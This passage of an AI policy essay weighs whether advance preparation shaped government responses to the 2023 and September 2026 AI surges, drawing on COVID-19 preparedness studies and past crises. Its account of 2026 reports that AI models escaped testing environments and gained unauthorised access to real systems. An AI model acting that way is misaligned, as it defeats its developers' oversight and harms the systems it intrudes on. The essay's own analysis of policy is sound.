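| Case | Text ready before ChatGPT | Capacity | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | No | Yes | Yes |
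| Biden's order | In part | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Some | Yes |
| SB 1047 | No, Wiener introduced it in 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| China's rules on generative AI | Some, from its own earlier rules | Little | Little |

Three separate effects and a baseline make four unknowns, so five cases would be just enough in principle. Adding an effect for each of the three possible pairs makes seven unknowns, which is too many for five cases, so the surge can't test Kingdon's claim that the groups depend on each other. The columns for capacity and arguments are also nearly identical. They differ only for the EU, where the entry "some" is debatable.

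The three groups are easier to tell apart by the traces they leave. Text can leave matching wording, as in the order's definition of red teaming. Arguments affect what a policy covers, and the best evidence is that Western governments took up loss of control while China's first draft rules on chatbots didn't. Capacity affects how soon a government can do technical work, and Britain's quick start is the best example. The evidence on capacity is the weakest, because no similar government tried to build an institute that quickly without researchers from the safety community.

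Researchers may eventually be able to judge the usefulness of tests separately from that of the people who designed them. The British institute has released Inspect, its platform for running safety evaluations, as open-source software, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report*. If a government with few safety researchers of its own adopts Inspect, its results would give some idea of how useful a test is without its designers.

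## Do other sudden crises give better evidence?

The surge offers too few cases to separate one kind of groundwork from another, so the obvious next step is to look at other crises. With twenty cases, ten of them prepared, luck alone would give those ten the best outcomes only one time in 184,756, compared with one in 20 in the earlier example with six cases. Real results would be much messier, but twenty cases can reveal a pattern that six can't.

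Other crises give better evidence only if someone picks them without regard to how they turned out. People who argue for preparation tend to cite crises after which a government passed a measure it had already prepared, which introduces survivorship bias. After a gunman killed 20 children at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, American gun-control groups had draft laws, allies in Congress and a president on their side. Four months later, wider background checks and a ban on assault weapons both failed in the Senate. A list of cases where preparation seemed to work omits this failure, as well as governments that coped well without preparing.

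### COVID-19 and the preparedness index

The COVID-19 pandemic is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on preparedness, because experts had graded almost every country just before it began, and the same virus then reached nearly all of them within months. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, published the Global Health Security Index with two partners. The index scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, as well as their health systems, compliance with international norms, and political and social conditions. The United States scored highest with 83.5, followed by Britain with 77.9, and Equatorial Guinea scored lowest with 16.2.

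This avoids several of the problems with the AI surge. The index existed before the outcome, it included badly prepared countries, and deaths are easier to compare than the quality of AI policies. But nobody assigned preparedness at random. Countries that score well tend to be richer and better governed, and often have older populations, all of which could affect how many people die.

In early studies of COVID-19, countries that scored higher on the index tended to do worse. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found a correlation of 0.31 between a country's score and its COVID-19 deaths per million. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and a positive one here means that countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths. The researchers had expected well-prepared countries to detect their first case sooner and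 to lose fewer people. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, lists six analyses from March to October 2020, and higher scores went with worse results in all six. Four of them reported correlations, which ranged from 0.31 to 0.41.

### How measurement reversed the result

A country with few laboratories may have as many COVID-19 deaths as one that tests widely, but attribute most of them to other causes. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which countries with weak testing had commonly undercounted deaths by a factor of 50 to 100. Preparedness could therefore raise the recorded death count without more people dying.

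Age matters just as much, since the virus was far more dangerous to old people and the best-prepared countries tend to have more of them. Ledesma and colleagues dealt with both problems in 183 countries. For under-reporting, they used excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times, for 2020 and 2021. For age, they calculated a comparative mortality ratio:

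ratio = excess deaths ÷ deaths expected from the country's age structure

To get the expected deaths, they took the American COVID-19 death rate in each age group, multiplied it by the number of people that age in the country, and added up the results. Suppose two countries of equal size each have 20,000 excess deaths. The first has many pensioners, so American death rates would predict 25,000 deaths there, and its ratio is 0.8. The second is much younger, with a prediction of 5,000, so its ratio is 4. The two death tolls are equal, but the second country did five times worse for its age structure. (These figures are invented.)

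Before the age adjustment, the correlation between the index and excess deaths was 0.11, too weak to distinguish from zero. After it, the correlation was −0.39, so better-prepared countries tended to have fewer excess deaths for their age structure. When Ledesma and colleagues also adjusted for income per person, each additional 5 points on the index was associated with an age-adjusted death ratio 0.21 lower, compared with a world average of 1.79. Using another country's age-specific death rates instead of America's made almost no difference.

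A 2024 follow-up, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, separates the two corrections. It compares death rates 300 days after each country's first reported case, adjusting for income. A 10% higher preparedness score was associated with a 3% higher reported death rate. After correcting for missing deaths, the death rate was 7% lower, and after also correcting for age, it was 10% lower. Only the last figure is even borderline significant, so the change of direction is clearer than the size of any effect.

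The date of the count can reverse the result too. Goldschmidt followed 20 European countries, comparing the same scores with reported deaths per person throughout. The correlation between the two was 0.52 in July 2020, roughly zero at the end of that year, −0.55 in July 2021 and −0.71 at the end of 2021. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia had some of the lowest death rates in the first summer and some of the highest a year later. The virus had not yet hit them hard when the first papers came out. Judging the groundwork on AI at the end of 2023 carries the same risk of measuring too early.

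### Objections that remain

Careful work corrected the bad early finding, but the corrected finding also has problems, some of them serious.

Much of this evidence depends on which estimate of excess deaths one accepts. Many countries don't register all deaths, so modellers have to estimate the rest. Ledesma and colleagues took their main figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle. When they substituted estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, the relationship with the overall index disappeared. They suggest that those two models rely more heavily on reported deaths, which would bring back some of the original bias. Critics of the Seattle institute think its model is the one at fault. The statistics blog post *Lancet finally publishes letters shooting down erroneous excess mortality estimates* (2023) quotes one of them, Ariel Karlinsky,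 whose letter appeared in the journal with four others. Karlinsky also helped to produce the World Health Organization's estimates, so he wasn't neutral.

Several of Ledesma's co-authors worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped create the index. It is reassuring that they still published the result that went against them. Their main analysis used the index's 2021 edition, which came out after the pandemic began and could have reflected it, but the 2019 edition gave nearly identical results.

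A bigger difficulty is that Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, had already corrected for age and under-reporting and still found no meaningful relationship. They used data from the same Seattle institute, covering 177 countries up to September 2021. Instead of excess deaths, they looked separately at how many people caught the virus and what share of those infected died. None of the preparedness indices they tried predicted either outcome. Trust was a better predictor. If the association is causal, raising trust between citizens to at least Denmark's level in every country would have prevented about 40% of infections (range 24% to 51%).

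Wealth could also explain these results. In Goldschmidt's European countries, income per person predicted excess deaths as well as the index did (−0.71 against −0.69). In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) avoided modelled deaths by using 59 countries with complete monthly records. Across all 59, higher index scores went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But within advanced and emerging economies separately, the relationship was no longer statistically significant in most years. They conclude that the index mostly measures a country's general capacity. That may be right, although splitting 59 countries into two groups also makes a modest effect harder to detect.

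Boyd, Baker and Wilson reach a more favourable conclusion in *The Global Health Security Index*. They used the 2019 scores, adjusted for income and corruption, and separated islands from other countries because islands could close their borders. Among non-islands, a country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people could expect about 27 fewer if its score were 10 points higher. Among islands, the score made no difference. Islands averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000 and non-islands 193, so being an island seems to have helped more than most kinds of preparation.

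| Study | Countries | Outcome | Higher scores went with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haider and colleagues | Worldwide | Reported deaths, to mid-2020 | More deaths |
| Goldschmidt | 20 in Europe | Reported deaths | More deaths in mid-2020, fewer by mid-2021 |
| Bollyky and colleagues | 177 | Infections, and deaths per infection | No clear difference |
| Ledesma and colleagues | 183 | Excess deaths, adjusted for age | Fewer deaths, but only with one of three estimates |
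| Boyd and colleagues | 189 | Excess deaths, adjusted for age | Fewer deaths, except on islands |
| Jang and colleagues | 59 | Excess deaths from full records | Fewer deaths overall, mostly no clear difference among similar economies |

Headley, Kim and Tozan (2025), in *Countries’ progress towards Global Health Security (GHS) increased health systems resilience*, used a stronger design than any of these, difference-in-differences, which removes the effects of fixed differences between countries, such as being an island. Their study of 191 countries found, according to Boyd and colleagues, that higher scores prevented falls in childhood vaccination from 2020 to 2022. That is a benefit of preparation, but a different one from fewer COVID-19 deaths.

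Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023) defend the indices in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, arguing that a failure to predict deaths doesn't prove a measure of preparedness invalid. This is fair, since a government can have good plans and ignore them. The United States ranked first on the index, but 40 of the 57 high-income countries did better on Ledesma's ratio. However, the chance that leaders will ignore plans lowers their value to anyone deciding whether to pay for them.

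Preparedness probably saved some lives, but researchers can't cleanly separate its effect from those of wealth and good government. The index's components are consistent with this. In Ledesma and colleagues' data, the mortality ratio had a correlation of −0.60 with general government effectiveness, −0.23 with having a national emergency plan, and −0.12 with having practised one, the last of which is not distinguishable from zero. Groundwork on AI policy was more like planning and practising than like effective government.

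COVID-19 is also only an indirect test of the claim about 2023. The index measured governments' capabilities rather than outside advocates' preparation, and the outcome was deaths rather than laws. The most direct lesson for 2023 is to be cautious about method, because even with more than 180 countries and an outcome as definite as death, researchers still disagree about the direction of the effect. Their answers have depended on how and when they counted.

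### Prepared measures that passed

The usual success stories are closer to the AI case because they concern laws. The blogger gabsherm, who thinks AI advocates have proposals but lack positioning, gives three from the United States.

The first is the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which published more than 80 recommendations on cybersecurity in March 2020. Nine months later, news broke that hackers had got into government networks through software made by SolarWinds. In 2022 Congress drew heavily on the commission's work when it passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. gabsherm says roughly 80% of the recommendations were implemented over five years, a far higher rate than for the ten AI recommendations of 2020. The commission's successor organisation has reached about that figure by counting recommendations nearing implementation as well as finished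 ones.

The hack can't explain most of that record. Congress put more than twenty of the recommendations into its annual defence bill, which it passed on 11 December 2020, two days before the SolarWinds hack became public. The reporting law took another fifteen months, and by then a ransomware attack had shut down a major fuel pipeline. The commission also had an advantage that few advocates can copy, because four of its members, including both co-chairs, were sitting members of Congress who could introduce its proposals and vote for them.

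gabsherm's second example is the bank rescue of 2008, whose terms are said to come largely from a three-page Treasury proposal drafted months before the crisis. This seems to run two documents together. In April 2008 two Treasury officials, Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel, wrote a contingency memo of about ten pages, nicknamed "Break the Glass", which proposed buying mortgage assets from banks. The three-page bill dates from September, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers had failed. Even the April memo wasn't written in calm times, since another investment bank, Bear Stearns, had collapsed in March.

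The memo gave the Treasury a head start, and the September bill followed its main idea. But the House of Representatives voted the plan down on 29 September before passing a much longer version on 3 October. Within two weeks, the Treasury had turned to buying shares in banks instead, which the memo had listed as an alternative. The preparation seems to have helped mostly by getting officials to think through their choices early, and less by supplying text that stayed in the final law.

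The Patriot Act is the clearest case of old proposals passing quickly. President George W. Bush signed it 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and gabsherm describes its backbone as existing surveillance proposals that had lacked political will. Congress had refused Justice Department requests for some of these powers in the 1990s, and the attacks changed legislators' willingness to grant them much more than they changed the arguments.

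It also shows that a prepared measure needn't be a good one. The government later used the Act to justify collecting records of millions of Americans' phone calls, which the public learned in 2013 from Edward Snowden's leaks. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the Act didn't authorise the programme, and Congress ended it. Supporters still think that other parts of the Act made terrorism easier to prevent. But legislators usually scrutinise a proposal less in a crisis, even though one they have rejected in normal times may deserve more scrutiny then.

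A fourth example, from Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), is the Kigali Amendment of 2016. It extends the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, to hydrofluorocarbons, coolants that warm the climate. Chatham House says a full American-led draft was ready years before governments agreed, and argues that the draft sped up the eventual agreement.

The United States, Canada and Mexico certainly had a draft early, and had been submitting versions of it since about 2009. By 2015, however, the European Union, India and a group of island states had drafts of their own, and the final text gave different groups of countries different deadlines, which negotiators had to settle at the end. Governments also worked towards the Kigali deal slowly, without a sudden crisis to prompt it, so it provides little evidence of what happens when an issue suddenly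 gets attention.

In all four cases the main preparers were officials, legislators or diplomats, as gabsherm acknowledges for the three American ones. The officials who wrote a Treasury memo already knew about it, whereas the AI safety community needed sympathetic officials to notice its work. Having former colleagues in the White House reduced that disadvantage.

### How Chatham House chose its crises

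Chatham House's main case studies are a better sample than a list of successes. They are the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and COVID-19. Chatham House explains in the report's third chapter that it chose them for their different levels of global impact, how far countries' outcomes depended on one another, and the variety of the responses. It treats COVID-19 as a cautionary tale, so the sample includes at least one failure.

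Chatham House concludes from these cases that crisis governance works best when it can use existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. Central banks and finance ministries could act immediately in 2008. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was new when WannaCry hit the health service, but it had enough technical credibility to coordinate a response. During COVID-19, the World Health Organization had no means of enforcement, and countries mostly acted on their own.

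The conclusion is plausible, but three cases can't firmly support it. Chatham House attributes the success of the 2008 response to four conditions: harm that hit all the major economies, existing institutions, a shared understanding of the problem, and concentrated authority. There are more conditions than crises, so nobody can tell which conditions mattered, and the researchers identified them knowing how each crisis had ended. Some details also fit the conclusion poorly. An independent researcher stopped WannaCry's spread by buying a domain name, while some hospital trusts shut down their own systems because central advice hadn't reached them in time. The World Health Organization had existed for over 70 years when COVID-19 appeared, so having an institution in place is not enough.

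### Measuring what advocates achieve

None of these examples compares places that had advocates with places that didn't. The political scientist Michael Mintrom made that comparison in his 1997 article *Policy Entrepreneurs and the Diffusion of Innovation*. He studied school choice, policies that let parents pick their children's school, in the 48 contiguous American states from 1987 to 1992. He identified which states had a policy entrepreneur in Kingdon's sense by surveying people involved in education policy.

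Mintrom then used event history analysis, which estimates the chance that a state will act in a given year if it hasn't already. States with policy entrepreneurs were significantly more likely to consider school choice, and more likely to approve it. This held after he allowed for other influences, such as opposition from teachers' unions and what neighbouring states had done.

This design has several advantages over the AI case. It covers forty-eight states over six years, which gives up to 288 yearly observations. Some of the states never acted, and some, unlike the Western governments of 2023, had no advocates at all. Because the analysis works year by year, it can show whether advocates speed a policy up, which the comparisons between governments couldn't show for AI groundwork. It can also measure copying between neighbours.

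Mintrom's study has a common weakness, since advocates may have chosen states where they expected to win. Survey respondents may also find it easier to name an energetic advocate in a state where the policy passed. The study supports the general claim that advocates can affect legislation, but school choice spread gradually, so it doesn't test whether work done before a shock helps after one. American states have considered enough AI bills since 2023 for someone to try a similar study of them.

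### A starting estimate for 2023

Weighing the evidence about 2023 requires a prior, which is an estimate of how likely a claim was before seeing that evidence. The earlier calculation about the executive order used even odds. These cases allow a slightly better but still rough estimate.

A prior of about 60% seems reasonable for the claim that groundwork shaped a policy's content when the people who did it had colleagues in government, as they did in Washington. The bank rescue and the Patriot Act show that officials in a hurry use what they already have, and Mintrom's study of states suggests that advocates matter more generally. The prior shouldn't be much higher, because most of the examples came from people looking for successes. It should probably be below 50% for outsiders with a published proposal and no contacts.

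The prior that groundwork caused a government to act at all should be much lower, perhaps 20%. Congress would surely have passed some counterterrorism law in 2001 without old drafts, and the Treasury would have had to do something about the banks. These cases don't justify any particular prior about whether the prepared policy was good.

Starting from a prior of 60% instead of 50% makes little difference when the evidence is strong. With the invented probabilities used earlier, finding a dated draft in the final text of the order would raise 60% to 94% and 50% to 91%. An insider's claim to have mattered would raise 60% only to 66%, and most of that figure would come from the prior.

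## Which lessons carry over to a later crunch period?

People in AI policy have drawn lessons from 2023 for the next time governments take a sudden interest, and some of those lessons conflict. Chatham House wants countries to have agreements drafted in advance. Leicht, an AI policy researcher, thinks advocates pushed for binding rules too early. Others recommend written crisis plans, or shifting effort from research to lobbying. This advice was originally based on a single surge, but a second one began in September 2026, which allows a rough test of each lesson.

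A lesson counts as supported here if the two surges would probably have looked different had the lesson been wrong. It counts as compatible if they would have looked much the same either way, and as unsupported if there is hardly any evidence for it.

### The surge of September 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards. The best-known incident involved Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* also covered nationwide protests against data centres that July, so part of the public was already uneasy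 about AI.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at the two companies, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He said both companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. His post had over 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He quit two months before his equity would have vested, which made it hard to accuse him of talking up the company's value.

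People more famous than Coxon had given similar warnings for years with little effect. In *Push for AI regulation mounts*, Kahn (2026) attributes the difference to the summer's incidents, people's own experience with AI agents, and Anthropic's upcoming sale of shares to the public. This is plausible, but Kahn was writing only a week after the post, and nobody knows what would have happened if Coxon had resigned in June.

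The companies responded quickly. The day after Coxon's post, OpenAI's head of global affairs published *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, which called for mandatory national safety rules (Lehane, 2026). Two days later, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI favoured coordinating a slowdown across the industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for a coordinated slowdown or pause among labs in democratic countries, and said that some of the coordination would need an exemption from antitrust law.

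President Trump called the issue a "hoax" and posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China.

Congress had plenty of bills to choose from. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes four bipartisan efforts. One would make large developers publish safety frameworks and would override state laws on AI development for three years. Another would have the Energy Department test advanced models, including for loss of control. A third would require a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were still working on the fourth. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)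 reports that some senators were also debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

None of the bills had enough support. Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by 16 September, eight days after Coxon's post, the chance to legislate before November's midterm elections was "essentially shut". The main Senate talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A Republican objection also blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, though the Senate passed two of his other bills, on health-care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

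The White House chose a voluntary agreement instead. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes the accord, which Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors still have no deadline for finishing their work.

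The first White House commitments came in 2023, nearly eight months after ChatGPT's release. The 2026 commitments came three weeks after Coxon's post, or about eleven weeks after the Hugging Face incident. Washington reacted much faster the second time, but again secured promises that the companies were willing to make.

Both sides also spent money on the elections. Leading the Future, a political fundraising group that opposes strict AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million, some of it from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour safeguards. The industry campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. He lost, though by one account the margin was only about four points rather than the expected 10 or 15. The Center for AI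 Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported that the November midterms had favoured candidates backing AI regulation. This is weak evidence that AI decided any seats, because the center itself wants regulation and voters had many other concerns.

Congress does not appear to have passed an AI safety law by early December. Democrats had turned their attention to preventing AI's worst harms, according to the Associated Press (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026), so political interest in the subject had at least continued after the election.

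### What was ready, and why this isn't a clean repeat

Much more was ready in September 2026 than in November 2022:

| Ready before Coxon's post | What came of it by early December |
|---|---|
| SB 53, California's safety law of 2025 | A watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it with the release of its Astra models |
| Four more California bills, already through the legislature | OpenAI endorsed them the day after the post |
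| Federal bills on frameworks, testing and shutdowns | None seems to have become law |
| A proposed antitrust exemption for AI | Amodei said some coordination would need one |
| METR, a non-profit that evaluates models | Amodei named it as his preferred on-site reviewer |
| Written crisis plans | Some people reportedly found them useful after the Hugging Face incident |

Several of these go back to 2023 or to people who were active then. METR grew out of ARC Evals, one of the first partners of Britain's taskforce. The Thune–Klobuchar bill builds on one that the same two senators got through committee in the previous Congress. Senators had also already tried to add an antitrust exemption to a defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

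The 2023 surge left both advocates and opponents better prepared for the second one. The opponents now had campaign money, practised arguments about China and a president who had already revoked Biden's order. The failure to pass a federal law therefore doesn't show that preparation achieved little. If the advocates' preparation raised a bill's chances by 20 percentage points and the opponents' lowered them by 20, the bill would do as well as if nobody had prepared, even though both sides' work mattered a lot.

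The timing differed too. Coxon's post came eight weeks before an election, when Congress had little time left to legislate. The models were also far stronger and had already broken into real systems. The second surge is therefore useful for ruling out some strong claims, such as the idea that enough public alarm will produce a law by itself, but not for measuring what the groundwork contributed.

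### Keep drafts ready

Chatham House argues that decision-makers have no time to negotiate from scratch once a crisis hits. Its report sets three conditions for a ready-made agreement to work. Governments must already have settled the core of the agreement, including its scope, the main obligations and roughly how to enforce it. The rest must be modular, so that governments can adapt it to the crisis that occurs. And governments must be able to enforce the agreement through existing bodies. Some tools don't need a treaty. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to a financial shock caused by AI.

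The first condition is hard to meet. Countries that agree on obligations and enforcement have already negotiated most of a treaty, and Chatham House thinks binding global action to stop autonomous systems from escalating a crisis is decades away at best. It suggests leaving the hardest questions, such as who bears the costs, until governments are ready to approve the agreement. That makes a draft easier to write, but governments would then have to settle those questions during the crisis, when they have the least time.

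The September surge shows that drafted bills alone aren't enough, because Congress had several and seems to have passed none. But eight days is far too short to write a good bill, so anyone who started on 8 September had no chance of finishing one in time. The watchdog group could cite SB 53 immediately because it was already law.

The evidence is compatible with this lesson but doesn't establish it. Drafts may well be necessary to pass a law quickly, though neither surge includes a case where a draft clearly made the difference. Chatham House accepts that using a draft still depends on political will at the time.

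### Write a crisis plan

Someone who works in AI policy wrote a memo for an event in early 2026 urging every AI organisation to prepare for its own equivalent of February 2020, the last weeks before COVID-19 took over politics. The memo recommends writing a detailed checklist of tasks for each of the one to three most likely crises and revising it twice a year. Each organisation should then use the checklist to work out what it would wish it had done before the crisis, such as getting to know the staff of the right congressional committees. The memo's rationale is that people in a crisis use strategies they already know because they have no time to think of new ones.

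The author later reported hearing from some people that planning inspired by the memo was very helpful in responding to the Hugging Face incident. This is hearsay from the person whose idea it was, who didn't say what those people did differently or whether the planning changed any decision. An admission from the head of a European think tank is a little more persuasive. When Anthropic's Mythos model drew attention to AI's hacking abilities earlier in 2026, the think tank tried to use the moment, but made mistakes and was too slow.

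One objection to preparing in advance is that people will plan for the wrong crisis. Few checklists would have included a resignation post with 115 million views. According to the memo, most guesses will probably be wrong, but an imperfect plan is better than none. That is reasonable for tasks that hardly depend on what triggers the crisis, such as deciding who calls which office and who can speak to journalists. False alarms are a bigger problem, because an organisation that declares an emergency too early can damage the credibility of everyone else in the field.

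So the evidence fits this lesson too, but doesn't establish it. Still, following it takes little effort, and the speed of events in September makes it look more sensible than the events of 2023 did.

### Build institutions before seeking binding rules

In December 2024, a little over two months after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Leicht argued that early pushes for binding rules had damaged advocates' credibility. For example, warnings about AI-assisted pathogens left some officials more alarmed than the evidence justified, and advocates who had relied on those warnings were trusted less when later evidence suggested that the current risk was limited.

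Leicht also thinks the pushes trained an opposition. A rule aimed at future dangers is easy to campaign against because it brings paperwork immediately and makes nobody's life noticeably better for years. The opponents of SB 1047 now know each other and know which arguments work. Leicht would have used the first policy window to build and protect safety institutes, whose recommendations he expected to be very influential when the next window opened.

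In Washington, they had little visible influence. None of the officials Stan lists as attending the meeting on the accord's deadlines came from the American institute, and the companies will hire their own auditors. The White House did want some of the institute's senior staff, so it may have valued them more than the institute itself. Leicht could fairly answer that the institute was vulnerable because Biden's government created it alongside more contentious policies, the kind of entanglement he warned about.

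The history of SB 53 is harder to reconcile with his view. This lighter successor to SB 1047 became law despite the first bill's veto, and OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, now lists SB 53 among the laws it has supported. The early defeat may have helped by familiarizing legislators with the subject and making the second bill look moderate. The damage to credibility may not have lasted either. Advocates had warned for years that models might escape their developers' control, and in 2026 some models did get out of their test environments.

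Leicht concedes that his argument is less persuasive if 2023 was the only chance to act, or if AI's dangers arrive in a sudden jump. People who expect a short crunch period often believe one or both, so they have the least reason to follow his advice.

The evidence supports his claim that institutions are easier to create than binding rules, since Britain and the United States each founded one within a year of ChatGPT's release. It is compatible with his claim that the early pushes did more harm than good, but doesn't establish it. Opponents did organise, but AI companies would probably have organised against binding rules whenever those came up, because they had so much at stake.

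### Don't rely on wake-up calls

When told that their proposals are politically impossible, many advocates reply that some shocking event will soon change that. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht compares this with French defence policy in the 1930s. France took Germany's threats as a reason to finish the Maginot Line, and in 1940 the German army went around it.

He gives several reasons why a shock may not help. Near-misses rarely make national news. Investigators may not trace a cyberattack or an epidemic to AI until politicians have turned to other issues. The first big scandal could be about something like deepfakes, which would make different experts and laws relevant. The first shock probably matters most, because politicians will have taken sides by the time of the second.

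Most of these worries did not come true in September 2026. The summer's incidents did limited damage but still primed the public for Coxon's warning. Nobody had to trace them to AI because the companies announced them, which criminals won't do. Attention also went to loss of control, which the AI safety community cares about most. Politicians had already encountered the issue in 2023, but Kahn thinks the idea of AI killing people reached the general public only in 2026.

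Leicht was right that politicians had taken sides, though. Trump and Johnson rejected new restrictions within a week, and Cruz and Klobuchar could not agree on a bill. An advocate who relied entirely on waiting for the public to become concerned would have had about as favourable a shock as anyone could plan for, and still no federal law by December.

This is the best supported of the five lessons. Advocates got some things from the surge, including a voluntary accord and OpenAI's support for bills it had declined to endorse. The new Congress may yet pass more. But it is now hard to argue that alarm alone would be enough.

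Leicht's two pieces of advice are in some tension. He suggests that advocates wait to push for rules until the risks are more tangible, but he also warns that tangible harm may never create an opportunity they can use. The two are consistent only if advocates use the waiting time. That is why he also recommends alliances with groups such as unions, which might be at the centre of the debate if the first shock is about jobs.

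### Put political will before more research

The head of the European think tank that was too slow after Mythos also argued in mid-2026 that the field needs political will more than new ideas. The author discloses that the think tank does this kind of lobbying, and tells readers to discount the argument accordingly.

Companies already neglect cheap safety measures, such as consistently reporting incidents, so the author argues that inventing more won't help much. The author thinks the important audience is roughly 100 to 1,000 decision-makers, many of whom have never had a serious conversation about losing control of AI. American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, but the author would prefer equal numbers, or even three advocates per researcher.

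Some of the numbers in the argument are shaky. By mid-2026, 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. The author says this number doubles every five and a half months, but growing from five to 40 in about 40 months means doubling about every 13 months. The author also cited a researcher's estimate that a strong international agreement would cut the risk of an AI takeover from about 45% to 7%. The researcher has since raised the 7% to about 19%, which makes the relative reduction 58% rather than 84%, and says much depends on how well governments carry out the agreement.

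Research becomes important again for carrying out policy well. One reader objected that today's tests may not work on systems that keep learning after release. If so, governments with plenty of political will could end up enforcing tests that miss the danger. The author replied that mandatory reporting and outside evaluation would reveal when the tests stop working, and that companies won't volunteer such data. That is a good argument for mandatory reporting, but how many researchers the field should have remains an open question.

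The events of September fit the claim that the obstacle was a lack of political will, because Congress had bills and the leaders of two major labs were asking for action. But they don't show that more lobbying would have helped. Public opinion seems to have changed because of a set of technical failures and the testimony of someone who had spent three years doing research inside the labs, and a career lobbyist could not have written Coxon's post. This lesson is unsupported as advice on how to divide people or money between research and advocacy.

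### How a crunch period would differ

Some people think the crunch period has already begun, in which case September 2026 was part of it. If it hasn't, it will probably differ from 2023 in ways that affect which lessons carry over.

| | 2023 | A likely crunch period | Lessons this weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | About a year for the main measures | Months to a few years for everything | Institutions first; political will first |
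| Company power | Labs were influential, but the public could use most of their best models | Labs may rely on models that outsiders have never seen | Drafts; institutions without legal powers |
| Organised opposition | Little until 2024 | Well funded from the start | Holding back to avoid provoking opponents |
| State capacity | Almost none for testing frontier models | Testing institutes and some laws exist | Building new institutions |
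| Reality of the harm | Mostly predicted | Partly visible | Holding back to protect credibility |

Time is the most important difference. New York's RAISE Act takes effect about 13 months after the governor signed it, and the EU's extra duties for the most capable models began to apply some 20 months after negotiators agreed on them. With delays like these, rules agreed at the start of a one-year crunch would take effect after it ended. There would also be no time to build an institution and let it earn a reputation before asking for rules. Changing minds one meeting at a time is slow as well. The think-tank head cites an experiment in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the best methods known, shifted attitudes by only 0.08 standard deviations. Short timelines therefore strengthen the case for preparing drafts and crisis plans in advance.

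Drafts meant only for governments are less useful when companies hold much of the power. Chatham House notes that private companies hold most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail. If a lab used its strongest models mainly to build the next ones, officials might not know that the crunch had started, in which case an agreement designed to take effect in an emergency would go unused. A testing institute that relies on voluntary access would have the same problem. People preparing for this would need contacts and agreed procedures inside the companies, or a law already in force that requires the companies to report.

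Opponents are now organised whatever the safety community does. Leicht's advice to avoid provoking them made more sense in 2023, when organised opposition could still be avoided. His suggestion of broader alliances holds up better, because allies are more useful against well-funded opponents.

Governments also have more ability to act than they did in 2023. According to the Center for AI Safety, the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026 and had lifted the restrictions by early July. Officials in 2023 had no comparable experience. A second testing institute adds less than the first, so the useful work now is probably keeping existing institutes staffed and independent. Outside experts may also matter less than they did in 2023, when hardly anyone in government understood the models.

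Visible harm makes warnings easier to believe, which removes one of the main drawbacks Leicht saw in speaking early. But it also leads politicians to focus on the harm they can see. Some people in AI policy expect that a wave of attacks by hackers using freely downloadable models would lead governments to restrict those models. Such restrictions might reduce hacking, but they would do very little about the risk of a leading lab losing control of a system it had never released.
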